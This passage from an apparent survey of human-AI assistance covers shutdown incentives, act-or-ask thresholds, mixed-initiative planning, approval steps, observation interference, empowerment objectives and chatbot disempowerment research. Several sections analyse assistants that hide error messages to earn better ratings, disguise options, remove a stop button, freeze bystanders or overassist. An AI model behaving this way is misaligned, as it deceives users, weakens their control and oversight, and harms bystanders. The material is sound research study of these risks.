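The training process also has these incentives. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition, the training process is usually an agent, but the finished policy usually isn't, because it is frozen and won't adapt however people interfere with its actions. An AI that plans while it runs is an exception because it can respond to a new override without further training.

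*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) distinguishes three ways to make an AI accept shutdown: indifference, ignorance and uncertainty. Q-learning is an example of ignorance because it acts as if nobody will ever change its actions. It has no reason to resist an override, but it learns nothing from one about what its owner wants. In the off-switch game, which relies on uncertainty, the AI infers from a refusal that the action was probably bad. An assistant trained by Q-learning on the wrong reward will try to shred the receipts again tomorrow, so its owner has to be there to stop it each time.

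## Dividing and revising a plan together

A person who repeatedly has to stop an AI from doing the same thing would do better to change the plan before the AI starts. In mixed-initiative planning, the human can edit the goals, constraints and steps, do some steps personally, and take over from the AI or hand work back during the task. This takes the human's time, so the AI needs a rule for when to involve them.

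### Act, ask or wait

Horvitz worked out such a rule in 1999. An AI is considering an action and believes with probability p that the user wants it. The AI can act or wait, and the user either wants the action or doesn't. Each of the four outcomes has a *utility*, a number for how good it is for the user. Waiting here means leaving the user alone, whereas the AI in the off-switch game proposed its action and then waited for an answer.

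Suppose that filing the notes is worth 10 if the owner wants them filed. If the assistant waits, the owner does the filing, which is worth only 4 because of the effort. Filing notes that the owner wanted left alone is worth −6, and leaving them alone is worth 0. On average,

acting is worth 10p − 6(1 − p)

waiting is worth 4p + 0(1 − p)

The two are equal at p = 0.5, so the assistant should act if p is higher than that. For any four utilities, the threshold is

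p* = L / (G + L)

where G is what acting gains over waiting if the user wants the action, and L is what it loses if they don't. Here both are 6. The threshold changes with what the owner can do:

| | Act, wanted | Wait, wanted | Act, unwanted | Wait, unwanted | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner can file the notes alone | 10 | 4 | −6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Owner can't file them alone | 10 | 0 | −6 | 0 | 0.375 |
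| Owner can file them, and can easily undo unwanted filing | 10 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 1/7, or about 0.14 |

The assistant has a reason to hold back if the owner can do the job, but the owner's ability to undo its mistakes is a reason to go ahead. The last row assumes that the owner notices every mistake. If they notice only half, an unwanted filing is worth −3.5 on average and the threshold rises to about 0.37.

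The assistant can also ask the owner whether to file the notes. Suppose a question takes a little of the owner's attention, so that asking is worth 8 if they want the notes filed and −1 if they don't. With the other utilities as in the first row, the assistant should wait if p is below 0.2, ask if it is between 0.2 and about 0.71, and act if it is higher. But if unwanted filing is also worth −1, asking is never the best choice, because answering an unnecessary question is then as bad for the owner as undoing an unnecessary action.

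In LookOut, Horvitz's scheduling program, p came from a text classifier trained on about 1,000 emails. Users could set the utilities or the thresholds themselves. Horvitz points out that the utilities also depend on the user's situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, while a user in a hurry loses more if the program does nothing, which lowers it. LookOut could also do part of a task when it was missing information. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

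If the probability and the utilities are accurate, the user does at least as well on average with an AI that follows the rule as when left alone, because the AI can always wait. In *Position*, Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) object that rules like this one govern what an AI does within a description of the task that may be incomplete. For example, an assistant whose only options are "file" and "leave" may be right to be 95% sure of "file", but then file the notes alphabetically when their owner wanted them filed in their present order. Kaur and colleagues add that decisive action can destroy the evidence of such a mistake, because nobody can tell from the alphabetized notes that the old order meant something.

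### Planning a day on Mars

People who build the plan themselves can add what the task description leaves out. NASA worked this way with Spirit and Opportunity, the rovers that landed on Mars in January 2004. Scientists deliberately asked for more observations than a rover could make in a day, and a human planner had to fit as many as possible into the next day's plan. The ground team had 19.5 hours for the whole process. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues describe the program the planner used in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*.

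MAPGEN treats a plan as a set of activities linked by constraints, and works out when each activity can start. Suppose two observations must both start between 10:00 and 12:00, the second at least 30 minutes after the first. The first can start no later than 11:30 and the second no earlier than 10:30. Each remaining start time is part of at least one valid plan. If the human planner drags the first observation from 10:00 to 11:15, MAPGEN moves the second from 10:30 to 11:45, the smallest change that keeps the plan valid. If the planner tries to drag the first observation past 11:30, the observation stops at 11:30.

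This guarantees that the plan satisfies the constraints in the program's model, whatever changes the human makes, but it also gives the human less freedom. Planners sometimes wanted to break a rule temporarily while rearranging the plan, and MAPGEN didn't allow it. Its developers designed a way to switch rules off and on again but never had the chance to build it.

MAPGEN doesn't guarantee the best plan. To respond quickly, it gives up on an activity that takes too long to fit in, and it allows more time for activities with a higher priority. Planners could choose how much to leave to it:

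- "Plan all" built the entire plan automatically.
- "Plan selected goals" added the observations that the planner had picked to the existing plan.
- "Place selected goals" added one activity as close as possible to a time the planner chose.

"Plan all" came close to its goal of scheduling the largest possible number of observations, but planners rarely used it. The human planner had to defend the finished plan at a meeting of scientists and mission specialists, and a plan produced all at once was hard to explain. These plans also neglected preferences that nobody had managed to write down as rules, such as which observations the scientists would least mind losing. Planners preferred to add a few observations at a time, checking and adjusting as they went. NASA was still using the program after more than two years, according to *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*.

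Bresina and colleagues thought the clearest need was for better explanations, especially of why an activity would not fit. MAPGEN could list a minimal set of conflicting constraints, but that set could contain hundreds. Only the developers used these lists when working on plans. Later work shortened the lists about tenfold, which could still leave dozens of constraints to read before a meeting.

### When a good plan looks wrong

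A shorter list of constraints may still not address what puzzles the human. In *human-aware planning*, the AI also plans around what the human believes. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) distinguishes the human's goals and abilities from the human's beliefs about the AI's goals and abilities, both of which the AI has to estimate.

Suppose the desk drawer has started to jam, so the assistant plans to file the notes in a cabinet in the hall, which takes 5 minutes. The owner doesn't know the drawer jams and thinks using it would take 2 minutes. The assistant's plan is the best one available, but it looks like a waste of time to the owner, who may well cross it out.

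The assistant can explain that the drawer jams. This is *model reconciliation*, which changes the human's model until the plan makes sense in it. The two models may also differ in ways that don't matter here, such as whether the lamp works. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), the original method searches combinations of these differences until it finds a model in which the plan has the property in question, such as being the quickest. The method then presents only the changes that led to that model.

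The assistant could instead struggle with the drawer. This would be an *explicable* plan, one that is close to the best in the owner's model. If the drawer takes 8 minutes, it is better to explain and use the cabinet, which takes 6 minutes, including 1 for the explanation. If the drawer is only a little stiff and takes 5.5 minutes, the assistant should use it, as the owner expects. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) notes that explicable plans can take the robot too much time or effort, or even be impossible, as this one would be if the drawer wouldn't open.

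According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), studies in which people saw planning problems on a map suggest that they understand explanations of this kind and consider them necessary. The method can guarantee that the plan will look right to the human after the explanation, provided that the AI knows what the human believed beforehand, which the original work assumed. The plan may still be wrong, because the AI's own model may be wrong. The explanation therefore also gives the owner a chance to correct the assistant, since they might try the drawer and find that it opens if lifted slightly.

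### Never without a capable controller

Some plans need a particular person to act at a particular moment. A car that can drive itself only on well-mapped roads needs its driver to take over before it reaches an unmapped one. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) distinguishes machines that plan for human help from those that don't. A robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck in a corner and waits there hasn't planned for help, but one that texts its owner to ask for a lift to the next floor has.

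Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, turn this into a decision process. The state includes who is in control, c, and each action includes who should be in control next, ĉ. If the plan calls for a change of controller, the probability of reaching state s' with c' in control is

T_c(s' | s, a) · ρ(c' | s, c, ĉ)

T_c describes what happens when c carries out action a, and ρ describes how the attempted handover turns out. The driver may be distracted, so under ρ the car can stay in control when the plan assigned control to the driver. A separate model chooses the messages the car sends to the driver, which become more insistent as time runs out.

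A state is *live* if whoever is in control can act there, and a policy is *strong* if it guarantees that the state always stays live. Suppose a route over an unmapped road takes 30 minutes, a fully mapped one takes 40, and 5% of handovers fail. If there is a lay-by before the unmapped road, the car can pull over when the driver doesn't respond, so a strong policy can take the short route. Without a lay-by, one trip in twenty would leave the car driving a road it can't handle, so a strong policy takes the long route, however much time the short one would save on average. The guarantee depends on Wray and colleagues' assumption that the car can always abort a handover safely. In the full version of the paper, they show that their vehicle model provides the guarantee and test the model on road data from ten cities.

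The guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes what the human can do. The driving example treats the human as capable on every road, but Zilberstein cites research in which drivers failed to slow down enough for a curve unless they had looked across it five to eight seconds before. A driver who takes the wheel three seconds before the curve keeps the state live in the model but may still leave the road. The model also gives zero probability to a change of control that the plan didn't call for, so it can't represent a driver who grabs the wheel because the car is making a mistake.

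A designer may have to ask for the human's cooperation when the human can act freely. *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems* (2015) considers a human and a robot who must never work on the same part at once. The robot's controller can stop it from reaching for a part that the human holds, but can't stop the human from reaching for one that the robot holds. If the designer treats the human as an adversary, there is often no safe controller. The paper's method instead computes guidelines that restrict the human as little as possible and keep the system safe as long as the human follows them.

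### Planning with language-model agents

Agents built on language models can plan for a much wider range of tasks, since the plan can be a list of steps in ordinary language. These lists have no formal constraints for a program like MAPGEN to enforce, so the user has to do more of the checking. In *Magentic-UI*, which can browse the web, run code and handle files, the plan assigns each step to the user or to one of several AI agents. While the plan runs, the user can pause it, take over the browser to do something like choose a different seat on a shuttle bus, and hand control back. If the agents need a new plan halfway through, the user has to approve that too. The agents may ask the user to clarify the task, but they should ask for help only after trying to manage without it.

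The researchers tested the system on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that can require web searches, files and code. Language models played the user:

| | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 30.3% | – |
| With a user simulated by a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With a simulated user who had extra information about the task | 51.9% | 10% |

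A little help therefore improved the results a lot. But the extra information included a plan that a person had written for solving the task, and the simulated user also gave the final answer in 18% of the tasks because the agents had not produced one. The totals don't show how much of the gain came from better plans, help along the way or these answers. People working alone score 92% on GAIA, so the pair did much worse than a human alone would have, though with far less human effort. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models would do better by themselves.

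Twelve people also tried the system for an hour, with three tasks running at once. They often edited the plans, usually to add personal preferences, and one found editing easier than writing a plan from scratch. But three participants were disappointed that the agents ignored their changes.

In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how people edit a plan. Their system draws the plan as a graph in which each box is a step for one agent, and arrows show which results each step needs. Thirteen people from an industrial research lab had to fix any errors in the plans they received and find the right answer. They could change the graph by hand, describe a change to the whole plan or to a selected part, or have a language model merge or split steps.

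People switched between these methods according to how much effort each took, how much control it gave them and how likely it was to break the plan. Editing by hand was slow but did exactly what they wanted. Asking for a new version of the whole plan was easy, but the results felt unpredictable. Letting the model merge or split chosen steps was a popular compromise. These extra tools reduced effort, but people produced slightly better plans with only the basic ones.

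He and colleagues then measured how well a language model carries out such requests, using 1,150 deliberately broken plans. The basic method of rewriting only the selected part left every other step unchanged. When the model rewrote the whole plan, it sometimes changed steps that nobody had mentioned, though rarely more than 3% of them. But on maths problems, plans rewritten as a whole led to the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 54.5% for plans rewritten in part. For repairs that required adding a missing step, the figures were 86% and 13%.

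Part of the reason is that the model was given only the selected part in the partial rewrites. When it was also given the rest of the plan, the 54.5% rose to 65.7%, closing a little over a third of the gap. The requests were also worded differently, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a user who protects most of the plan from unwanted changes may end up with one that no longer works, and will discover this only by running it or checking it carefully.

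### What an approval step guarantees

People don't always check carefully. He and colleagues found that participants examined the intermediate results at the start of a session, but as they tired, they accepted answers that merely looked plausible. Meanwhile, their trust in the system's editing tools grew. In the study of *Magentic-UI*, one participant noticed that the agent wasn't taking aquarium prices from the official website, but decided "I'm just gonna trust it". Both studies were small, and researchers were watching the participants, so they are weak evidence of how often people check or interrupt agents in everyday work.

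*Magentic-UI* also asks for approval before certain actions. Its developers label each kind of action according to whether it can be undone. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model judges whether to ask. Let f be the share of harmful actions that lead to a request, and d the probability that the user recognises a harmful action and refuses it. The share of harmful actions that go ahead is then

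1 − f · d

If f is 0.95 and d is 0.9, about 14% go ahead. If the user tires and d drops to 0.5, more than half do. (These values are made up for illustration.) Developers can make f equal to 1 for a kind of action by always requiring approval, but they can't set d. An approval step therefore guarantees only that the action waits until somebody approves it, which gives that person a chance to notice a mistake. Users can give up even that chance. *Terminal Is All You Need* (De Masi, 2026) describes coding agents with permission modes that range from only making suggestions to working without any approval.

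Asking more often raises f but may lower d. Half of the participants in the *Magentic-UI* study saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, and three found it excessive to approve a change to the plan that they had just requested. They did want to approve payments. It seems sensible to save requests for actions that the user can't undo, since noticing those afterwards wouldn't help.

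The Mars planners were probably much better at approving a plan than someone who clicks "accept" on a finished list. They had built the plan piece by piece and knew they would have to defend it to critics. MAPGEN also enforced the formal rules, so the planners could concentrate on what the rules didn't cover.

Four participants in the *Magentic-UI* study wanted a third option besides "approve" and "reject" that would let them redirect the agent. Rejecting a wrong action stops it but doesn't produce the right one. Users who know how to do the step can take over the browser and do it themselves, but those who don't must choose between the agent's way and no result, so they may approve actions they have doubts about.

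### Helping too early

Assistance can also go wrong without any harmful action, if the AI does a step that the person would have managed, or wanted to learn. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, tested when language models step in. A small language model played a student who solves problems in writing. A teacher saw the reasoning 50 characters at a time and could either keep waiting or send one message. The researchers compared four language models with 25 people in the teacher's role on 30 brain teasers:

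| | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 94% | 74% |
| Stepped in when the student would have succeeded alone | 72% | 37% |
| Average point in the student's reasoning | 24% of the way through | 74% of the way through |
| Messages that gave the full solution | 14.2% | 5.4% |

The student solved only 14% of the researchers' larger set of brain teasers alone, so a teacher who steps in early on these will usually be right that help is needed. But the models also stepped in early on maths problems, of which the student solved 70%. Across all subjects, GPT-5.2 interrupted 98% of the solutions that would have turned out correct. Telling the models to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference.

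When the models could see a student's whole solution and that it was correct, they stepped in less than 3% of the time. So they can leave a student alone when they know help is unnecessary, but when they aren't sure, they behave as if the threshold for acting were very low.

A low threshold makes some sense if only the current answer counts. The models' messages turned 25.5% of the answers from wrong to right and 5.4% from right to wrong. But the messages didn't reliably help the student with new problems that needed the same skill. For a person who wants to learn, struggling with a problem is valuable in itself, and the utility of waiting should include that value. In the filing example, if waiting is worth 8 instead of 4 when the owner could use the help, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

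The student was a language model, and one message about one problem is a poor test of learning, so the results are better evidence of how these models teach than of how people learn from them. Deleting a hint that came too early also doesn't undo the help, because the student has already read it.

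## How the AI changes what the human sees and can do

In an assistance game, the reward depends on the human's actions as well as the AI's, so the AI can raise it by getting the human to act differently. Suppose an AI assistant knows that the top drawer of a desk is full, and the desk's owner is about to try to put notes there. The assistant could tell the owner, remove the drawer's label so that the owner overlooks it, or lock the drawer. In each case, the notes go in the bottom drawer. But removing the label takes away information and locking the drawer takes away an option, and the owner may want either of these later.

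### Hiding information to help

In the original assistance game, both players see everything except θ, which only the human sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, let each player see only part of the world. A *partially observable assistance game* has the usual states, actions and shared reward, plus an observation function:

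O(o_H, o_AI | s', a_H, a_AI)

This is the probability that the human observes o_H and the AI observes o_AI when the world moves to state s'. The formula includes the AI's action because that action can affect what the human sees.

This influence can be good for the human. Suppose an assistant installs a program on a remote computer, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without an error log, running the experiment loses 0.5 points on average, so the person doesn't run it. With the log, they run it only when the installation worked, and the pair earns 0.5 points on average, so the assistant switches the log on. Under RLHF, an AI can gain by hiding error messages, because a person who doesn't see the error may give a better rating.

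In other games, the best assistant hides things. Suppose someone asks for a list of the available versions of a program. There are three, and only one works with the rest of their software. The assistant knows which one, but it can't talk to the person and can only remove entries from the list. The person earns 1 point for installing the version that works. With the full list they have to guess, and they are right a third of the time. If the assistant removes the two versions that don't work, they are right every time. (The example in the paper has ten versions.)

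Emmons and colleagues say that an action *interferes with observations* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the reward but given the human more information. One observation is more informative than another if the human could reconstruct the second from the first without knowing the state. Someone with the full list can reproduce the shorter one by crossing out entries, so removing entries counts as interference. Yet every optimal pair of policies in this game requires this interference.

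This is consistent with the classic result in decision theory that extra information never makes a single decision-maker worse off on average, since they can always ignore it. How much the person learns from a list depends on the assistant's whole policy. If entries vanished at random, the person would learn less from a short list than from the full one. But someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that don't work learns more from the short list. Emmons and colleagues prove that every game has an optimal pair of human and assistant policies in which the assistant, judged by its whole policy, withholds nothing. If another assistant policy with the same effects gave the human more information, the human could ignore the extra and act as before, so the pair would lose nothing by switching.

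The argument assumes that the human knows the assistant's policy. Such a human may be less certain about the world but won't be systematically wrong about it, so Emmons and colleagues call the effect interference rather than deception. A human who doesn't know the policy still installs the right version, but believes that the other two don't exist.

The assistant has no need to hide anything if it knows nothing the human doesn't, or if it can tell the human everything it has seen. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, even for assistants that can send text messages, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

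A message also lets the person correct the assistant when it is wrong, an advantage that the theorems don't measure. Suppose the assistant wrongly believes that version 2 won't work, though the person used it without trouble yesterday. If the assistant says "version 2 won't work", the person can install it anyway, but if it removes version 2 from the list, they can't. When the assistant is right, the two methods earn the same reward.

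### Short-sighted people and people who make mistakes

Besides hiding things to pass on what it knows, the assistant may hide them to find out what the person wants. Suppose someone chooses between two computers for a job today, and the assistant will choose another for them later. They care a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. Getting their favourite is worth 1 point today and 10 points later. Both of today's computers have ordinary processors, of different brands.

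If the assistant shows the computers as they are, a short-sighted person picks the brand they like. They earn 1 point, but the assistant learns nothing about the preference that matters later. If all preferences are equally likely, it guesses that preference correctly half the time, and the person averages 6 points in total. The assistant could instead make one of the computers look as if it had graphics chips, so that the person's choice reveals the preference that matters later. The person then gets the right brand only half the time, but later gets the right kind of computer, and averages 10.5 points in total.

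An optimal pair could avoid the disguise by agreeing on a code in which choosing the first computer means "I prefer graphics chips". Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, since people tend to choose the computer they like. They prove that neither the disguise nor the code is needed if the two players can talk freely in both directions. Letting only the assistant talk isn't enough, because only the person has the missing information. They add that asking before every decision would be a burden. But a single question would settle a lasting preference, so that burden seems a weak reason to show someone a computer that doesn't exist.

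A Boltzmann-rational person gives the assistant another reason to hide things. Suppose they have to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show them a full manual, which says which setting is better and by how much, or a summary that says only which is better. The table shows the average reward at different levels of the rationality parameter β, using the formula that Emmons and colleagues work out for β = 1:

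| β | Full manual | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 4.00 |

Boltzmann-rational people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The summary makes every choice look worth 4 points, the average of 1 and 7. At β = 1, the summary cuts their error rate from 27% to 2% when 1 point is at stake and raises it from 0.1% to 2% when 7 points are. The gain from the first change outweighs the loss from the second. At low values of β the loss is larger, so, perhaps surprisingly, the assistant should give full information to the people who make the most mistakes. Talking doesn't remove the incentive to give the summary instead of full information, because neither player knows anything that the other needs to hear.

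Emmons and colleagues simulated a game that combines human mistakes with private information. A person chooses one of five products, each worth the sum of two numbers. The person sees the first number, and the assistant sees the second for some of the products. The assistant can also hide products. If it sees none of the second numbers, hiding products only lowers the reward. The more second numbers it sees, the more products it should hide. When the person chooses almost at random, the assistant does best by hiding four of the five products, which makes the choice for the person. An assistant that mistook a careful person for a careless one would therefore take away a choice the person could have made well.

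### Rewarding the AI for a person's options

A designer can counter this by making the person's options part of what the AI maximises. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, add the human's *empowerment* to the AI's reward. They use a definition from 2005 by Klyubin and others:

E(s) = max over p of I(a₁, …, a_T ; s_T | s)

Here s is the present state, a₁ to a_T are the person's next T actions, and s_T is the state they lead to. I is the *mutual information*, which measures how much someone would learn about the final state from knowing which actions the person took. p assigns a probability to each sequence of actions. The formula uses whichever p makes I largest, so it measures what the person could do, regardless of what they usually do.

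If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. An owner who can put the notes in any of four drawers has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If the assistant locks two of the drawers, the owner has 1 bit. If it always moves the notes back to the same drawer, the owner has 0 bits, even though they can still open all four.

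The formula doesn't contain θ, so the AI can maximise empowerment without guessing what the person wants. In one illustration, a robot controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person and door D leads to the same place as door C, so opening B and C raises the person's empowerment, and opening the other two adds nothing. A robot that tries to infer the goal might open only B for someone who wants to go through C. Empowerment also favours certain kinds of help. For example, if heavy objects block a corridor, Du and colleagues want the robot to clear a path rather than carry the person to the other end.

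They compared the two approaches on a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know which square the person wants to reach. The table shows how often the person got there, and the average number of steps when they did:

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |
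| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers it from two wrong candidates | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

When the assistant has a short and correct list of possible goals, inferring the person's goal works clearly better than maximising their empowerment. If the goal is in the centre of the grid, the person then reaches it in little more than half the steps. But if the list is wrong or very long, the assistant sometimes puts a block on the square the person wants. The person waits beside it, the assistant learns nothing new from this, and neither of them moves again. Maximising empowerment would free the square, so Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

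Computing empowerment exactly takes too long in most realistic settings. In a study with human players of Lunar Lander, Du and colleagues used a rough substitute, the variance of the states that random actions lead to. The assistant learned to keep the rocket stable, and the players landed successfully more often.

### What counts as an option

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, make the idea practical for larger problems by measuring *effective empowerment*:

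expected value of Σ γ^t · I(a_H ; s⁺ | s_t)

where a_H is the human's action at time t, s⁺ is a state at some random later time, and γ discounts the future. The formula has no maximum over p. It uses the actions that the person really takes, so a system can learn it from records of their behaviour. Myers and colleagues used it to train assistants for a cooperative cooking game as well as the grid with blocks.

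They also prove that an assistant with high effective empowerment guarantees people a minimum average reward, if the assistant looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, that they could eventually reach any state, and that every state is equally likely to be the one they care about. The last assumption is rarely true, since most people care more about whether their notes are in order than about the exact angle of their lamp. The guarantee is also an average over all the goals people might have, so it doesn't ensure a minimum reward for any particular person.

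Measuring what people do creates a problem for correctability. Suppose an owner presses a stop button once in a thousand steps. The button provides 1 bit of empowerment under the original definition, because the owner can always choose to stop or continue. Its effective empowerment is only about 0.011 bits, because the owner almost always does the same thing. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment would lose almost nothing by removing the button.

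Both measures count states regardless of whether anyone wants them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that such a measure has no clear connection to the ability to attain goals. For example, giving the owner a combination lock with 1,000 settings adds about 10 bits of empowerment, while unlocking the drawer that contains their passport may add only 1 bit. The paper instead measures how well people can attain a wide range of possible goals and combines the results fairly across people and over time.

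### An assistant that stops at decisions

Programmers often use assistants that suggest the next piece of code. A long suggestion may contain a wrong guess about what the program should do, which the programmer then has to find and fix. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, use empowerment to decide where a suggestion should end. When a programmer's next code is easy to predict, typing it gives them little influence over how the program turns out, so the assistant should write that code and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

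Their method, called Empower, takes a finished program and cuts it at a random point. A language model then estimates how likely each following piece of text is, and the method finds the longest continuation for which

−log π̂(continuation | program so far) < η

where π̂ is the model's estimate of the probability and η is a threshold. Suppose the limit corresponds to a probability of 80%, and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 98% and 50%. The first three together have a probability of 84%, and adding the fourth brings it down to 42%, so the continuation ends after the third. Ellis and colleagues train the assistant to produce such continuations. They need no ratings, and no record of which suggestions people accepted.

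The training data came from 4,138 programming-contest questions, which a language model solved in place of a human programmer. The researchers compared Empower with assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length, and with untrained models, some limited to 10 or 20 *tokens* (short pieces of text). In tests where a language model again took the programmer's place, an 8-billion-parameter assistant trained with Empower led to more than twice as many correct programs as the best alternative.

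Eighteen people then worked on a contest-style problem, first alone and then with two assistants in random order. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which:

| | Empower | Untrained model, up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
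| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletions were statistically significant. Most people (61%) also found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be chance. The study is good evidence that people like an assistant that interrupts less, but weaker evidence that empowerment is the reason. The other assistant had no training, and an assistant trained to make short suggestions might have done as well as Empower.

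Predictability is also only loosely related to empowerment. Ellis and colleagues show that unpredictability is an upper limit on how much the programmer's next piece of text affects the future. Text that is hard to predict, such as a variable's name, may not matter, while predictable text can matter a lot. For instance, most programmers might store a date in the usual format, but this one has a good reason not to. The assistant would then fill in the usual format without treating it as a decision.

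### Options taken from bystanders

An assistant can also give its user more options by taking them from someone else. A manager's scheduling assistant that reserves the best meeting rooms, for example, leaves fewer for everybody else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define the disempowerment of a bystander as

D_B = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant)

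where J_B is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over time with later steps discounted. The reference assistant acts at random. If D_B is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. Yang and colleagues prove that this must happen if the assistant chooses actions that help the user and harm the bystander often enough for the losses to exceed anything the bystander gains elsewhere.

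They tested 400 random layouts of a small grid with walls and boxes, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The simulated user and bystander each tried to reach a series of goals. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of layouts in which it disempowered the bystander:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
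|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. So the choice of objective matters more when the assistant is more capable, but greater capability doesn't always increase harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

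They explain the 96% by saying that an assistant that infers the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. Laidlaw and colleagues' warning about an assistant that gains by preventing the human from acting applies here to someone the assistant isn't trying to help. An assistant with the empowerment objective gains less by stopping the bystander, because that objective already assumes the bystander will move at random.

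Other bystanders lost options without any such interference. One assistant pushed boxes towards a bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stayed on the goal square for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go to that corner.

The definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant that harmed bystanders as often as it helped them would score about 50%. This makes the rates near 50% hard to interpret, while the 96% is much stronger evidence. The bystanders also followed fixed plans, whereas a real person might complain or move the assistant out of the way.

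One remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. Among 106 layouts in which an assistant had disempowered the bystander, this change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals. A designer who wants this protection has to decide how to weigh one person's options against another's, and the assistant has to know what every bystander can do.

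### Disempowerment in real conversations

A chatbot can't lock anybody's drawer, but many people consult one before they act. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that

- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate
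- their value judgements don't reflect their own values
- their actions don't fit their values.

For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might ask a chatbot to write their comment on a plan to clear it. If they submit a comment that doesn't express their view, they are disempowered in this sense. Empowerment in bits would not capture this, because they could still have submitted any comment they liked, including one they wrote themselves.

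A conversation rarely shows a person's values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, which is how much a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes, for instance because the chatbot confirms a delusion or the user lets it make a personal decision. A language model rated this potential in each conversation from "none" to "severe". Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time.

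About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential to distort value judgements and severe potential to distort actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

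The researchers also looked for *actualised* disempowerment, where the user had visibly adopted a false belief or regretted an action. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the chatbot, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since most people who regret a message don't return to tell the chatbot. But nobody knows what these users would have believed or sent without the chatbot.

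In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their values, probably because they had noticed. Moderate and severe potential also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but a change in who leaves ratings may be part of the reason.

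High ratings for harmful conversations are a problem for training on approval. Sharma and colleagues tested one model that scores answers for such training and found that choosing its highest-scored answers did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

Assistance games also have a problem when an owner sends a message exactly as the assistant wrote it, because the message provides little evidence about the owner. An assistant that treated it as evidence of θ would be learning from its own suggestion, and would become more confident in its guess each time the owner accepted a suggestion.

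### Manipulation, side effects and loss of skill

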